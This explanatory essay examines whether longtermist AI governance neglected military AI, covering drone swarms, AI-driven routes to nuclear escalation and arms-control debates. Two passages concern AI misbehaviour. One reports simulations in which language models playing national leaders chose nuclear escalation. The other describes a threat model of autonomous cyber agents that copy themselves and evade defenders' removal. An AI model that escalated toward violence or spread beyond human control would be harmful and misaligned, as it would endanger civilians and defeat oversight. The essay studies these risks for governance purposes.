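# Military AI as a neglected subject in longtermist AI governance

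## What military AI covers, and the claim that longtermists neglected it

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from scheduling supply flights to choosing targets. Diplomats, lawyers and disarmament campaigners have argued about one part of it, autonomous weapons, for more than a decade. Researchers who study AI mainly for its possible effects on humanity's long-term future have mostly worked on advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people across most tasks, which many authors call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Since 2020 a few writers, including the legal scholar Matthijs Maas and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, have urged these researchers to pay more attention to military AI. Others in the same circles think the effort would do more good elsewhere.

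### The range of military AI

Militaries use AI for much besides firing weapons. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) lists the most commonly discussed uses as planning and logistics, intelligence analysis, finding weaknesses in computer networks to repair or exploit, early warning, missile defence, and autonomous vehicles in the air, on land or at sea. The US military was already using AI for logistics in the 1991 Gulf War, when it planned and scheduled transport with a program named the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claimed that this one application had paid back thirty years of investment in AI. In 2020, the political scientist Michael Horowitz still expected most military algorithms to be used in logistics and training, away from the battlefield.

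An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Dozens of countries have for years had one kind on their ships, automatic cannons that shoot down incoming missiles. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed systems able to engage targets without an operator. Autonomous attacks on people are newer and harder to establish. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya with no one controlling it. Drones capable of full autonomy have reportedly flown in Ukraine since 2022, though outsiders can rarely tell whether they are operating autonomously. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that such drones have been used in a few conflict zones but have not been widely rolled out.

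Much lethal AI falls outside that definition. In November 2020 assassins killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a machine gun whose operator was more than 1,000 miles away. The system reportedly used AI to correct for a delay of more than a second and a half, which let the operator hit a moving target. Because a person controlled the gun, it was not an autonomous weapon. Software that proposes targets for an officer to approve is not one either, but campaigners now worry about it too. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that after UN talks in November 2026 Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, warned of "AI in the targeting cycle" already on the battlefield.

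An early-warning program that interprets radar signals may form part of nuclear command and control (the warning systems, communications, people and procedures through which states order, launch or hold back nuclear weapons), even though it is not a weapon. Maas and colleagues see more danger of catastrophe there than in autonomous weapons. The choice of term therefore affects the argument, because rejecting "killer robots" as a global threat does not rule out a global threat from other military AI.

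### Two communities

Arms-control diplomats, specialists in humanitarian law, defence scholars and campaigners have worked on autonomous weapons the longest. Arms control covers agreements or shared norms by which states limit the development, possession or use of weapons. Since 2014 the main forum for autonomous weapons has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty that 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026 the members agreed to continue their discussions for two more years.

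Most of the argument there has been legal and ethical. Participants have asked whether a machine can comply with international humanitarian law, which among other things obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. They have also asked whether police use of such weapons would breach human rights law, and whether killing by machine offends human dignity even where it is lawful. Maas and colleagues observe that these questions concern the nature of the weapons, and that participants gave much less thought to how many people the weapons could kill. Some campaigners later took up the possible death toll. The best-known attempt is the *Slaughterbots* campaign of 2017 and 2021, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, depicted terror attacks by tiny drones with explosive charges.

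Defence scholars had begun to examine AI and nuclear stability before longtermists' neglect of military AI became a topic. The think tank RAND published a study of AI and the risk of nuclear war in 2018, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute followed with a volume on AI, strategic stability and nuclear risk in 2019.

Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority. The longtermist AI governance community is made up of researchers, institutes and funders who work on rules and institutions for AI mainly because of its possible effects on that future. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The community studies global catastrophic risks, which threaten very large loss of life across the world, and existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent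 loss of humanity's prospects. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* illustrates the community's usual concerns in its advice to donors, which covers global resilience, government capacity, coordination between the major players, and technical safety research.

The two communities overlap. The Future of Life Institute, for example, works on advanced AI and also campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its founder Max Tegmark was among the critics of the outcome in Geneva in 2026. The claim that longtermists ignored military AI is therefore untrue of at least one prominent organisation.

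### The claim in its authors' own words

Maas has worked in both fields. He took a doctorate in law at Copenhagen, worked at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and the Dutch embassy in Beirut, and then studied military AI and catastrophic risk at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), according to CSER's *Matthijs Maas*. He is now a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI's *Dr Matthijs M. Maas* describes his work as centred on international institutions for AI and the effect of AI on international law.

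Maas, Matteucci and Cooke posted their chapter on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in June 2022, and it appeared in an academic volume in August 2023. It opens with a review of what researchers on global catastrophic risk had written about military AI. The chapter defines a global catastrophe as an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least one million people across several regions within a span of minutes to several years. Maas and his coauthors admit that any such threshold is contestable, but they need one because weapons, unlike an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence, can cause death tolls close to it, in the hundreds of thousands or low millions.

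Maas and colleagues found that longtermist AI governance researchers had mostly discussed future, highly capable systems developed outside the defence sector. These researchers had studied military technology chiefly for historical lessons that might apply to advanced AI. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep dangerous nuclear research secret. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Others examined how states had competed over aerospace, cryptography, biotechnology and electricity. All of this research works "by analogy", in the words of Maas and colleagues, and leaves aside what they call the object-level question of whether military AI that exists now, or will soon, could itself be a global catastrophic risk.

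Maas is partly criticising himself, since the analogical studies include his own 2019 article on what nuclear weapons teach about arms control for military AI. In that article he dealt with military AI quite directly, but he asked whether states could control the technology and left open whether it could kill a million people. So the claim is narrower than "longtermists never wrote about military AI". The chapter lists three exceptions: a 2018 paper by Alexey Turchin on whether slaughterbots could wipe out humanity, a 2018 chapter by Turchin and David Denkenberger, and a 2021 chapter by Karina Vold and Daniel Harris on AI and existential risk.

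The wording is also moderate. Maas and colleagues write that existing research had, with few exceptions, paid "relatively little attention" to the subject. They call the study of military AI "vital" for people who work on catastrophic risk, but they also call continued research on advanced AI "critical" and never ask anyone to give it up. They add that advanced AI could be especially dangerous in military hands. Besides their requests to longtermists, they want defence scholars to take the reliability of AI more seriously, including its susceptibility to inputs that an adversary designs to fool it, and they want nuclear specialists to learn what AI could do to the systems they study. They propose more research, and more conversation between specialists who had read little of each other's work.

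Aguirre had made a different complaint in November 2020. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, he wrote that he and his colleagues at the Future of Life Institute had "gathered the strong impression" that parts of effective altruism were sceptical of the issue, though he had not seen anyone make that case "in any detail or in writing". His subject was narrower than Maas's. He covered only systems that combine AI with physical armaments, leaving out cyberweapons and any AI that helps people make decisions, including AI that identifies targets. Among these systems, he worried most about weapons that hunt people and less about weapons that attack crewed vehicles and installations, and he thought automated defences on ships uncontroversial. He suggested that readers "may want to have this issue higher on their list of concerns".

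A reader soon pointed Aguirre to two sceptical posts on the same forum, *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017) and *On AI Weapons* (2019), both by the pseudonymous author kbog. Aguirre replied that he had read them only after writing his own piece and that they had helped him understand the other side. He and kbog then had a long exchange in the comments. Detailed written scepticism therefore did exist, though it seems to have come from one person. Aguirre co-founded an institute that campaigns on this issue, so the fact that he had missed the posts suggests there was little discussion of the subject.

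### How good is the evidence of neglect?

The literature review is the best evidence of neglect, but it has limits. Maas and colleagues report no search terms or counts of papers. Their review is an expert reading of a field they know well, and their notes contain more counterexamples than the three they list. Shahar Avin, of the same Cambridge centre, had written with S. M. Amadae on machine learning and nuclear weapons for the 2019 Stockholm volume. In 2020, Avin, his Cambridge colleague Haydn Belfield and a third author sent evidence on defence procurement to the UK Parliament. Dafoe, a leading figure in longtermist AI governance, had discussed with Remco Zwetsloot in 2019 how insecurity about nuclear forces could push states to escalate in a crisis. None of these is a full study of military AI as a global catastrophic risk, but they show that people in the community had noticed the connection,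 so "relatively little attention" is about the strongest claim the evidence supports.

Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* also describes risks from AI in warfare as "under-studied and under-funded", and adds that the largest organisations in the field concentrate on humanitarian issues. All such claims call for some caution, because people who want others to work on a problem have some reason to find it neglected. Effective altruists commonly rank problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, so neglect is part of the case for working on a problem, and Aguirre argues for his cause in those terms.

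The chapter's reception on the Forum is much weaker evidence. The post invited comments and received none, but five of the nine posts listed under Maas's username, MMMaas, drew no comments, including a literature review on international AI institutions, a subject squarely within the community's interests. The military AI post earned 42 points, below the middle of his range but well above the lowest score, 16. It was also long, with an estimated reading time of 52 minutes. Aguirre's post on autonomous weapons received about 100 points and 31 comments, so Forum readers were willing to argue about the topic when someone presented a contestable case.

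The EA Forum's *Autonomous weapon* topic page is no better as a measure of interest. It lists only seven posts, two of them by kbog, and omits an October 2022 post in which Maas shared a think-tank report on AI and arms control. The low count probably reflects how posts are tagged as much as how much interest there is.

The narrow claim, that longtermist researchers had done little sustained work up to 2022 on whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe, still holds. The UN debate had not filled the gap, because its participants focused mostly on legality and dignity. The longtermists may still have been right to leave the problem to others, since a small community can't work on most problems.

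### The positions for and against engagement

Supporters of engagement argue that military AI could contribute to a catastrophe, above all by making nuclear war more likely, and that efforts to limit it would give governments and researchers practice for the harder job of governing advanced AI. They also think that too few of the existing specialists study the largest risks. Aguirre grouped the objections he had heard into three types, which were that autonomous weapons do more good than harm, that they are inevitable, and that they are "somebody else's problem" and the same effort would be better spent elsewhere. Sceptics add that a campaign against such weapons could itself do harm, for instance if it weakened only the countries that listened. The two sides disagree about how bad military AI could be, whether arms control would work and carry over to advanced AI, and who should do the work.

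## Could military AI cause a global catastrophe?

Researchers have described in some detail two ways military AI could cause a global catastrophe. Massed drones could kill people directly, or AI could make nuclear war more likely. Maas and colleagues worry more about nuclear war, because they doubt that drones will soon kill a million people, their threshold for a global catastrophe.

### Drone swarms

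Aguirre argued that small, cheap drones could be used as weapons of mass destruction. He imagined a weapon made of a microdrone, a bullet and smartphone components, and supposed that mass production could bring its cost down to $100. If half the drones kill someone, each death takes two drones, or $200. He doubled that to cover delivery, which gives $400 a death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. He thought that enough drones for such an attack could plausibly fit into one 40-foot shipping container. He considered this a weapon of mass destruction because one person could direct it without an army.

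At the same rates, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million. Even at $500 per drone, the total would be $1 billion, which many governments could pay. The success rate matters more than the price. If only one drone in a hundred killed someone, the attacker would need 100 million of them.

Maas and colleagues reply that states can already kill on this scale for the same cost or less. They cite estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb, $48.5 million for a Minuteman III missile with three warheads, and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. Swarms therefore look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "but not dramatically so". These figures leave out the billions a state must spend to develop its first nuclear weapon, which Aguirre had counted. So the comparison suggests that nuclear powers have little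 reason to build swarms for mass killing. But Maas and colleagues acknowledge that a state that can't get fissile material might still find drones attractive.

Their other reply was that nobody made enough drones. They cited a 2019 forecast by the defence information group Jane's that the world would buy more than 80,000 military surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Consumers bought about five million drones in 2020, so an attack on this scale might become possible if the whole commercial industry switched to making weapons, but that seemed unlikely.

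The war in Ukraine has made those figures out of date. President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In October the defence ministry said that deliveries had risen almost 3.7-fold on the same period of 2025, and the number of drones under contract 5.5-fold (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). Kyiv also claims that with allied money it could make more than 30 million a year, more than Russia and China combined (Udinmwen, 2026, *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production*). That claim is partly a bid for funding, and it is not reliable evidence of how many drones Russia builds. But even if Ukraine makes only half as many drones as Zelensky said, one country at war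 is making more than two million a year, so the argument from limited supply no longer holds.

Other parts of the reply still hold. Most of the Ukrainian drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* puts this year's output at 8–9 million. Because each of these drones needs a pilot, an attacker would still need an army. To turn them into what Aguirre described, someone would have to add software that reliably finds and attacks people without a pilot. Long-range drones are also much scarcer. Ukraine makes about 300 a day and plans to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). The current rate works out to roughly 110,000 a year. An attacker would have to carry short-range drones close to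 cities in several parts of the world before releasing them.

The war in Ukraine also casts doubt on the assumed success rate of one death for every two drones. At that rate, 10 million drones a year would kill five million people a year there, far more than the real toll. The comparison is rough, because many drones scout or attack vehicles, and soldiers disperse, jam signals and shoot back. People in an unprepared city would be easier targets. Even so, the assumed rate looks far too high for a long campaign against people who expect attacks.

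Kyle Bogosian, a sceptic who posts as kbog, had made a similar point in his exchange with Aguirre. He estimated that drones flying at 20 km/h would need half an hour to spread over a radius of 10 kilometres, by which time explosions and phone alerts would have sent people indoors. He wrote that microdrones costing $100 had a range of only about 100 metres, and that those able to fly several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Aguirre called this analysis highly speculative and said Bogosian was assuming strong defences everywhere and little progress in methods of attack. He also thought that small states were a greater danger than terrorists. Events since then support Bogosian's view that people who defend themselves are hard to kill, but also Aguirre's view that a determined state can expand production quickly.

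Some less familiar uses might do more harm per drone. Maas and colleagues mention swarms that spread chemical or biological agents, attacks on nuclear power plants, and mass repression or genocide by a government. Much of the danger in a chemical or biological attack would come from the agent itself. In a genocide, software that recognises faces or clothing could pick out members of a group, and a government might need fewer people willing to kill. But under the chapter's definition, a genocide confined to one country would not count as a global catastrophe, however many people died.

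### Six routes to nuclear war

Nuclear arsenals are already large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the target countries alone. Smoke from burning cities might also cool the climate and ruin harvests, though scientists dispute how severe this "nuclear winter" would be. The question about AI is therefore whether it makes nuclear war more likely.

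The chapter uses the scholar James Johnson's classification of escalation. Escalation is intentional when a state knowingly takes a dangerous step for strategic gain, for example because it believes it can destroy the enemy's weapons first. It is inadvertent when leaders act on wrong information. It is catalytic when a third party provokes war between two others by interfering with one side's command systems. It is accidental when human and machine failures combine to set off weapons without a deliberate, properly informed decision. Maas and colleagues then describe six ways AI could trigger one or more of these types of escalation.

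**Automated decisions.** A state could let software authorise a launch, or let it choose targets after a launch order without human review. The Soviet Union came close to automating launches with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Once switched on in a crisis, the system would launch the country's missiles almost automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, though a few human operators remained. A false alarm could start an accidental war. Maas and colleagues found little interest in such systems among governments today. They also note that training a model to recognise targets such as mobile missile launchers is difficult because developers have few reliable images of them.

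If AI speeds up conventional fighting, leaders will have less time to work out what is happening before they decide about nuclear weapons. A government that believes its enemy can act within minutes may hurry its own decision, even if the enemy has no such AI.

Nuclear forces depend on peripheral systems such as power grids, intelligence databases and the vehicles that carry warheads. A fault in the AI running one of these could mislead commanders or cut them off, even if nuclear command itself used no AI. An official promise to keep AI out of the launch decision would not cover these systems.

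**False information.** Leaders in a crisis rely on news and intelligence as well as radar. Fabricated video or large amounts of propaganda could persuade them that an attack was under way. A third party could produce such material to start a war between two rivals.

AI could help attackers hack into nuclear command systems, even ones that contain no AI. Some states use the same equipment to command conventional and nuclear forces, so an intruder trying to disable conventional forces could appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. The victim may also take a long time to identify the attacker. AI will help defenders too, and the chapter leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

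**Loss of strategic stability.** Deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, and submarines provide much of that ability because they are hard to find. Cheap autonomous vessels might track them. The state that owned the vessels might then be tempted to strike first, and its rival, fearing this, might use its own weapons before losing them. Drones sent only to watch nuclear forces could cause the same fear.

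The chapter calls these scenarios hypothetical. They are plausible, and Cold War false alarms show that nuclear warning systems do fail. But we can't estimate how much AI adds to the risk from a list of mechanisms. Some uses of AI could reduce the risk, for instance by helping an officer recognise a false alarm.

### The expected number of deaths

Aguirre tried to quantify the danger in 2020. He used estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, and of one to seven billion deaths in the first year of a large one. He assumed that autonomous weapons raise the chance of war by 10%, which must mean a relative increase, such as from 20% to 22%. The expected death toll is 0.005 × 0.1 × 1 billion, or 500,000, at the low end and 0.2 × 0.1 × 7 billion, or 140 million, at the high end, which he rounded to 150 million.

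He also gave a general version. Suppose that N soldiers would die in a war between human armies, that a nuclear war would kill M people, and that replacing the soldiers with machines raises the chance of nuclear escalation from Pₙ to Pᵧ. The replacement then changes the expected number of deaths by (Pᵧ − Pₙ)M − N. With 50,000 soldiers and a billion nuclear deaths, the machines do more harm than good if they raise the chance of escalation by more than one in 20,000.

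The whole argument rests on the 10%, which Aguirre did not derive from any data or model. He gave reasons for expecting an increase, the best of which is that opposing weapons would have to be unpredictable to each other and would react too fast for people to intervene. These reasons support an increase, but not any particular size. If autonomous weapons instead made nuclear war 10% less likely, then by the same calculation they would save up to 140 million lives.

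Bogosian thought autonomous weapons might well reduce the harm of war. In a 2017 post, he drew on his service in a field artillery unit to argue that soldiers seldom deliberate about each killing. An observer requests fire, other staff check the coordinates, and a gun crew carries out the order. He concluded that a machine that follows rules of engagement would be no less moral than the system it replaces. He answered the worry that governments will fight more often when they risk only machines by arguing that remotely piloted weapons have the same effect, and that a country can accept compensation for lost equipment more easily than for dead soldiers. He did not claim to have proved that robots would save lives, and his own model of the costs of war, from an undergraduate paper, allowed for either result, depending on how much more governments mind losing soldiers than losing machines. He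 also disclosed that he had begun work on a research proposal for the US Army.

In the comments on Aguirre's post, Bogosian estimated that if automation cut deaths in conflicts involving states by a quarter, from about 87,000 a year, it would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. He conceded that a 10% rise in the chance of nuclear war would outweigh this benefit, but he thought 10% was too pessimistic.

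That objection helps him little, even on his own numbers. He suggested a 10% chance of nuclear war and four billion deaths as middle values, for an expected toll of 400 million. A relative increase of less than 0.2% in the risk of war would cancel the 650,000 lives saved. The break-even point rises to 13% only at the bottom of Aguirre's range, with a 0.5% chance of war and a billion deaths. Bogosian came to agree that the risk of nuclear escalation mattered much more than some of the direct effects he had been discussing. Whether autonomous weapons raise that risk at all remains in dispute, and neither of them had evidence that could settle it. Bogosian's point about dead soldiers applies to border clashes and other small incidents, but it doesn't answer the worry about hidden submarines or false warnings, where a war could start before any soldier had died.

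### Will anyone let AI decide?

In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the defence writer Peter W. Singer argues that no government will let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Adversaries could manipulate the system's inputs, and there are no nuclear wars to train it on. American law calls for a human in the loop, and in late 2024 presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have authority to launch. Singer puts more weight on politics, arguing that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not give away their most important power. He adds that armed forces have little use for AI here because nuclear weapons mostly have large targets that planners chose long ago. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

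Singer nevertheless believes that AI is making nuclear war more likely. Governments that expect the leader in AI to win everything feel less secure the more they spend. They can count an enemy's missiles but have no good way to measure its AI, and deepfakes have already misled heads of state. He also points to hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to help them manoeuvre around sensors and defences and could cut a leader's time to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. But much of the lost time comes from the missile's flight path, and it is hard to say how much AI contributes. Of the six routes, his account removes only automated launch, which Maas and colleagues had already thought unlikely.

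Singer wrote partly in response to headlines about an experiment at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in a crisis. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from a 30-step ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents.

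At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the accident rule moved GPT-5.2 up from a lower step. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline.

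The 95% figure is the share of games with at least one nuclear strike, not how often the models chose nuclear weapons. The design also encouraged escalation. Some scenarios told players that an opportunity might never return, one of the two leaders had a risk-tolerant profile, and every game ended with a winner.

A larger test gave much lower figures. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios as multiple-choice questions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9% of answers. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts.

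These single questions do not reproduce the pressure of a long crisis, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that a language model's advice depends heavily on how someone sets up the question, and sometimes on chance. That would matter if leaders or their staff relied on it. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists. Singer thinks leaders would not follow such advice against their own judgement. Neither experiment can test this, because neither included a human leader.

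### Autonomous cyber weapons

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that both sides of this debate have overlooked a more likely danger, AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction. A drone that escapes control soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, but software can copy itself. An agent with copies in many countries could restore the parts that defenders removed, and nobody could be sure of having found every copy.

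States have reasons to build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening civilian lives gives them leverage over an enemy. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its government. Dubber and Lazar fear that competition would lead states to deploy these weapons before testing them properly.

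They answer the objection that autonomous agents are too unreliable by arguing that computer networks follow fixed protocols and are therefore easier for software to interpret than a battlefield. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 caused more than $14 billion in damage without being able to adapt. They also reject the objection that defenders would notice large models being copied, arguing that thieves have repeatedly moved hundreds of gigabytes out of well-resourced networks without timely detection. When they wrote, they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they considered independent planning its weakest part. That weakness has since shrunk, as AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Running one large model across many hijacked machines remains a harder engineering problem,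 but they expected well-funded states to solve it within a few years.

The argument that a rogue agent could spread widely is stronger than the argument that it could kill many people. A self-copying agent could reach several regions at once, which a drone swarm would struggle to do. But Dubber and Lazar define a catastrophe loosely, as an event that inflicts enormous losses, and they place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale. They don't estimate how many people a rogue agent would kill. The worms they cite were very costly but did not cause mass death, and engineers can often restore a damaged network or run it by hand. To kill a million people, an agent would probably have to keep power or water off across large areas for weeks or months, or disrupt the systems that nuclear forces depend on.

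## Would arms control work, and would it help with advanced AI?

Reducing the dangers of military AI would take some agreement among rival states. To judge whether this is realistic, Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, looked at how states had controlled nuclear weapons. He concluded that shared norms can slow a weapon's spread and that organised groups of experts can bring about agreements. He also warned that many military AI systems will remain prone to accidents, and that promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate safeguards.

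### Lessons from nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and all but five of its members promise never to acquire the bomb. Sweden gave up its weapons programme around the time it signed, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before it joined in 1991. Two other things also helped limit the spread: American protection made a bomb less attractive to many allies, and bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are hard to make. Putting targeting software on a drone requires nothing so scarce. The most advanced AI is closer to the nuclear case because training it takes huge numbers of specialised chips.

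Maas's second lesson concerns epistemic communities, networks of experts whose shared knowledge and aims shape what governments believe and negotiate. The political scientist Emanuel Adler described one behind the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles. Around 1960, American strategists and scientists worked out that such defences could be dangerous, because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's shield. The experts persuaded officials in Washington and put the idea to Soviet colleagues at scientific meetings. Soviet leaders at first saw nothing wrong with defending their cities, but they later came to accept the argument. Both governments also wanted to avoid the cost of a race in defences, so the experts may have supplied the reasoning more than the motive. Still, this is the most encouraging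 lesson for a small research community, because the network was small too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls on people who work on AI today to take a similar role.

The warning about accidents draws on the idea of a normal accident, a failure that complex, tightly linked systems will eventually produce, however carefully people run them. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked with satellites and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert. Human control worked that time, but the officers had several minutes and could consult independent sensors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crews of American Patriot missile batteries had much less time. Their system misidentified a British and an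 American aircraft as missiles, and the batteries shot both down despite human supervision, killing three airmen.

In a second 2019 article, on "innovation-proof" governance, Maas argued that new capabilities would overtake rules aimed only at killer robots. Some capabilities would fall outside the legal categories. For example, a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover software that only proposes targets. Other capabilities would change which dangers matter most, or what states want from the technology.

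Maas has also collected about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint, in which people seem to have held back from a technology they could have pursued. The collection is useful evidence that states don't always build whatever they can. It can't be used to estimate how often restraint works, because he was looking for cases of restraint, and some of the projects may have ended because they were expensive or unpromising.

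### When states accept limits

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, the defence analysts Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compared attempts to limit weapons from the crossbow to cluster munitions. They found that agreements are the exception, and that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which covers needless suffering, harm to civilians, and the danger that the weapon will upset the political order or destabilise a crisis. Military value counts most. Their best example, in CNAS's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is that states have banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive but also much more useful to them.

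Even a limit that states want may fail in practice. Scharre and Lamberth list four conditions that help: a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, armies that are able to stay within it, a way to check that others comply, and a small number of countries whose consent matters. The ban on permanently blinding lasers is simple and has held so far. Early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities collapsed because commanders found them too hard to follow in war. Once fighting starts, armies keep to a limit mainly because they fear that the enemy will retaliate in kind, and much less because other countries would disapprove.

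This advice conflicts with Maas's. A simple, narrow rule is more likely to hold, but new technology can more easily fall outside it. A broad rule covers more but leaves states to argue about what it forbids. Maas offered no definitive solution to this conflict, and there may not be one.

Scharre and Lamberth think that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that states could limit particular uses. A rule that only people may order a nuclear launch meets most of their conditions for successful arms control. Leaders don't much want to hand over that decision, the line is clear, and only nine states would have to accept it. Compliance would be hard to check, but a state would also gain little by cheating. A ban on autonomous weapons meets fewer of the conditions. The weapons are useful, especially where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Many countries could make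 them, and whether a drone needs a pilot can depend on its software alone.

### Aguirre's rehearsal

Aguirre wanted an agreement on autonomous weapons partly to help later negotiations. In his 2020 essay for the Future of Life Institute, he called governing these weapons a "dry-run" for governing AGI. Both problems involve a dangerous race, secrecy, and systems that people may be unable to predict or control. Armed forces are certain to be involved with autonomous weapons and may well be involved with AGI. He thought early versions of both are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later versions because they are competent.

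Aguirre did not expect the necessary institutions to appear quickly when AGI arrived. Governments already discussed AI in bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but these bodies deliberately left out military matters to make agreement easier, so their members got no practice with the disputes over power and security that would dominate an AGI race. He thought autonomous weapons would be the easiest subject for military powers to agree on, because the public disliked them, most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, and no strong lobby yet defended them.

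Aguirre also posted the essay on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka, who both worked on the site, were unconvinced. Pace thought there was a more than 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come out of science, engineering or commercial services, and he did not see how a treaty about warfare would help in that case. Aguirre agreed that the precedent would then matter less and the OECD would matter more, but he wanted to prepare for several possibilities.

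Pace was largely right about who would build advanced AI. The leading systems come from companies that sell them to businesses and the public. Aguirre was right that armed forces would want them too, as the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic illustrates. But a treaty on autonomous weapons would do little to govern how a company trains a general-purpose model, which is what longtermists mostly worry about.

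Pace also worried that a weapons treaty would use up goodwill that later rules on AGI would need. Aguirre saw no reason to think goodwill was limited. He expected each agreement to make the next one easier, though he allowed that goodwill might be spent like political capital. Pace clarified that he meant goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. If governments imposed a pointless and costly rule on military AI, companies would fight the next rule as well. That could happen with a badly drafted law on software, but it seems less likely with an agreement on drones that hunt people, since most AI companies do not make them.

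Pace also doubted that anyone could write a rule that worked, because a state could satisfy a "human in the loop" requirement by having someone sit in an office and press "confirm" every time. Maas had similar doubts about human control but did not treat them as a case against arms control in general. Pace thought campaigners should have a workable proposal before they start. Aguirre answered that a hard problem can still be worth working on, and that good ideas had come up once his institute brought experts together.

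Habryka objected more broadly that most regulation does harm. He argued that laws and treaties have to be simple and hard to evade, and that governments seldom repeal them when circumstances change, so some problems may have no good rule. Aguirre replied that armed forces will have some policy on autonomous weapons whether or not diplomats agree on one. He also thought Habryka was making the wrong comparison, because a treaty on autonomous weapons would be more like the Biological Weapons Convention or the Outer Space Treaty than like rules for businesses, and he considered those two treaties "almost unreservedly good".

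His examples are weaker than he suggested. Habryka reported that legal experts he had interviewed found the Outer Space Treaty ambiguous and did not expect it to hold up in the long run. Another reader defended the treaty as a remarkable achievement for 1967 and blamed later governments for failing to update it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret bioweapons programme after joining. Neither treaty fully succeeded, though both may still have done more good than harm.

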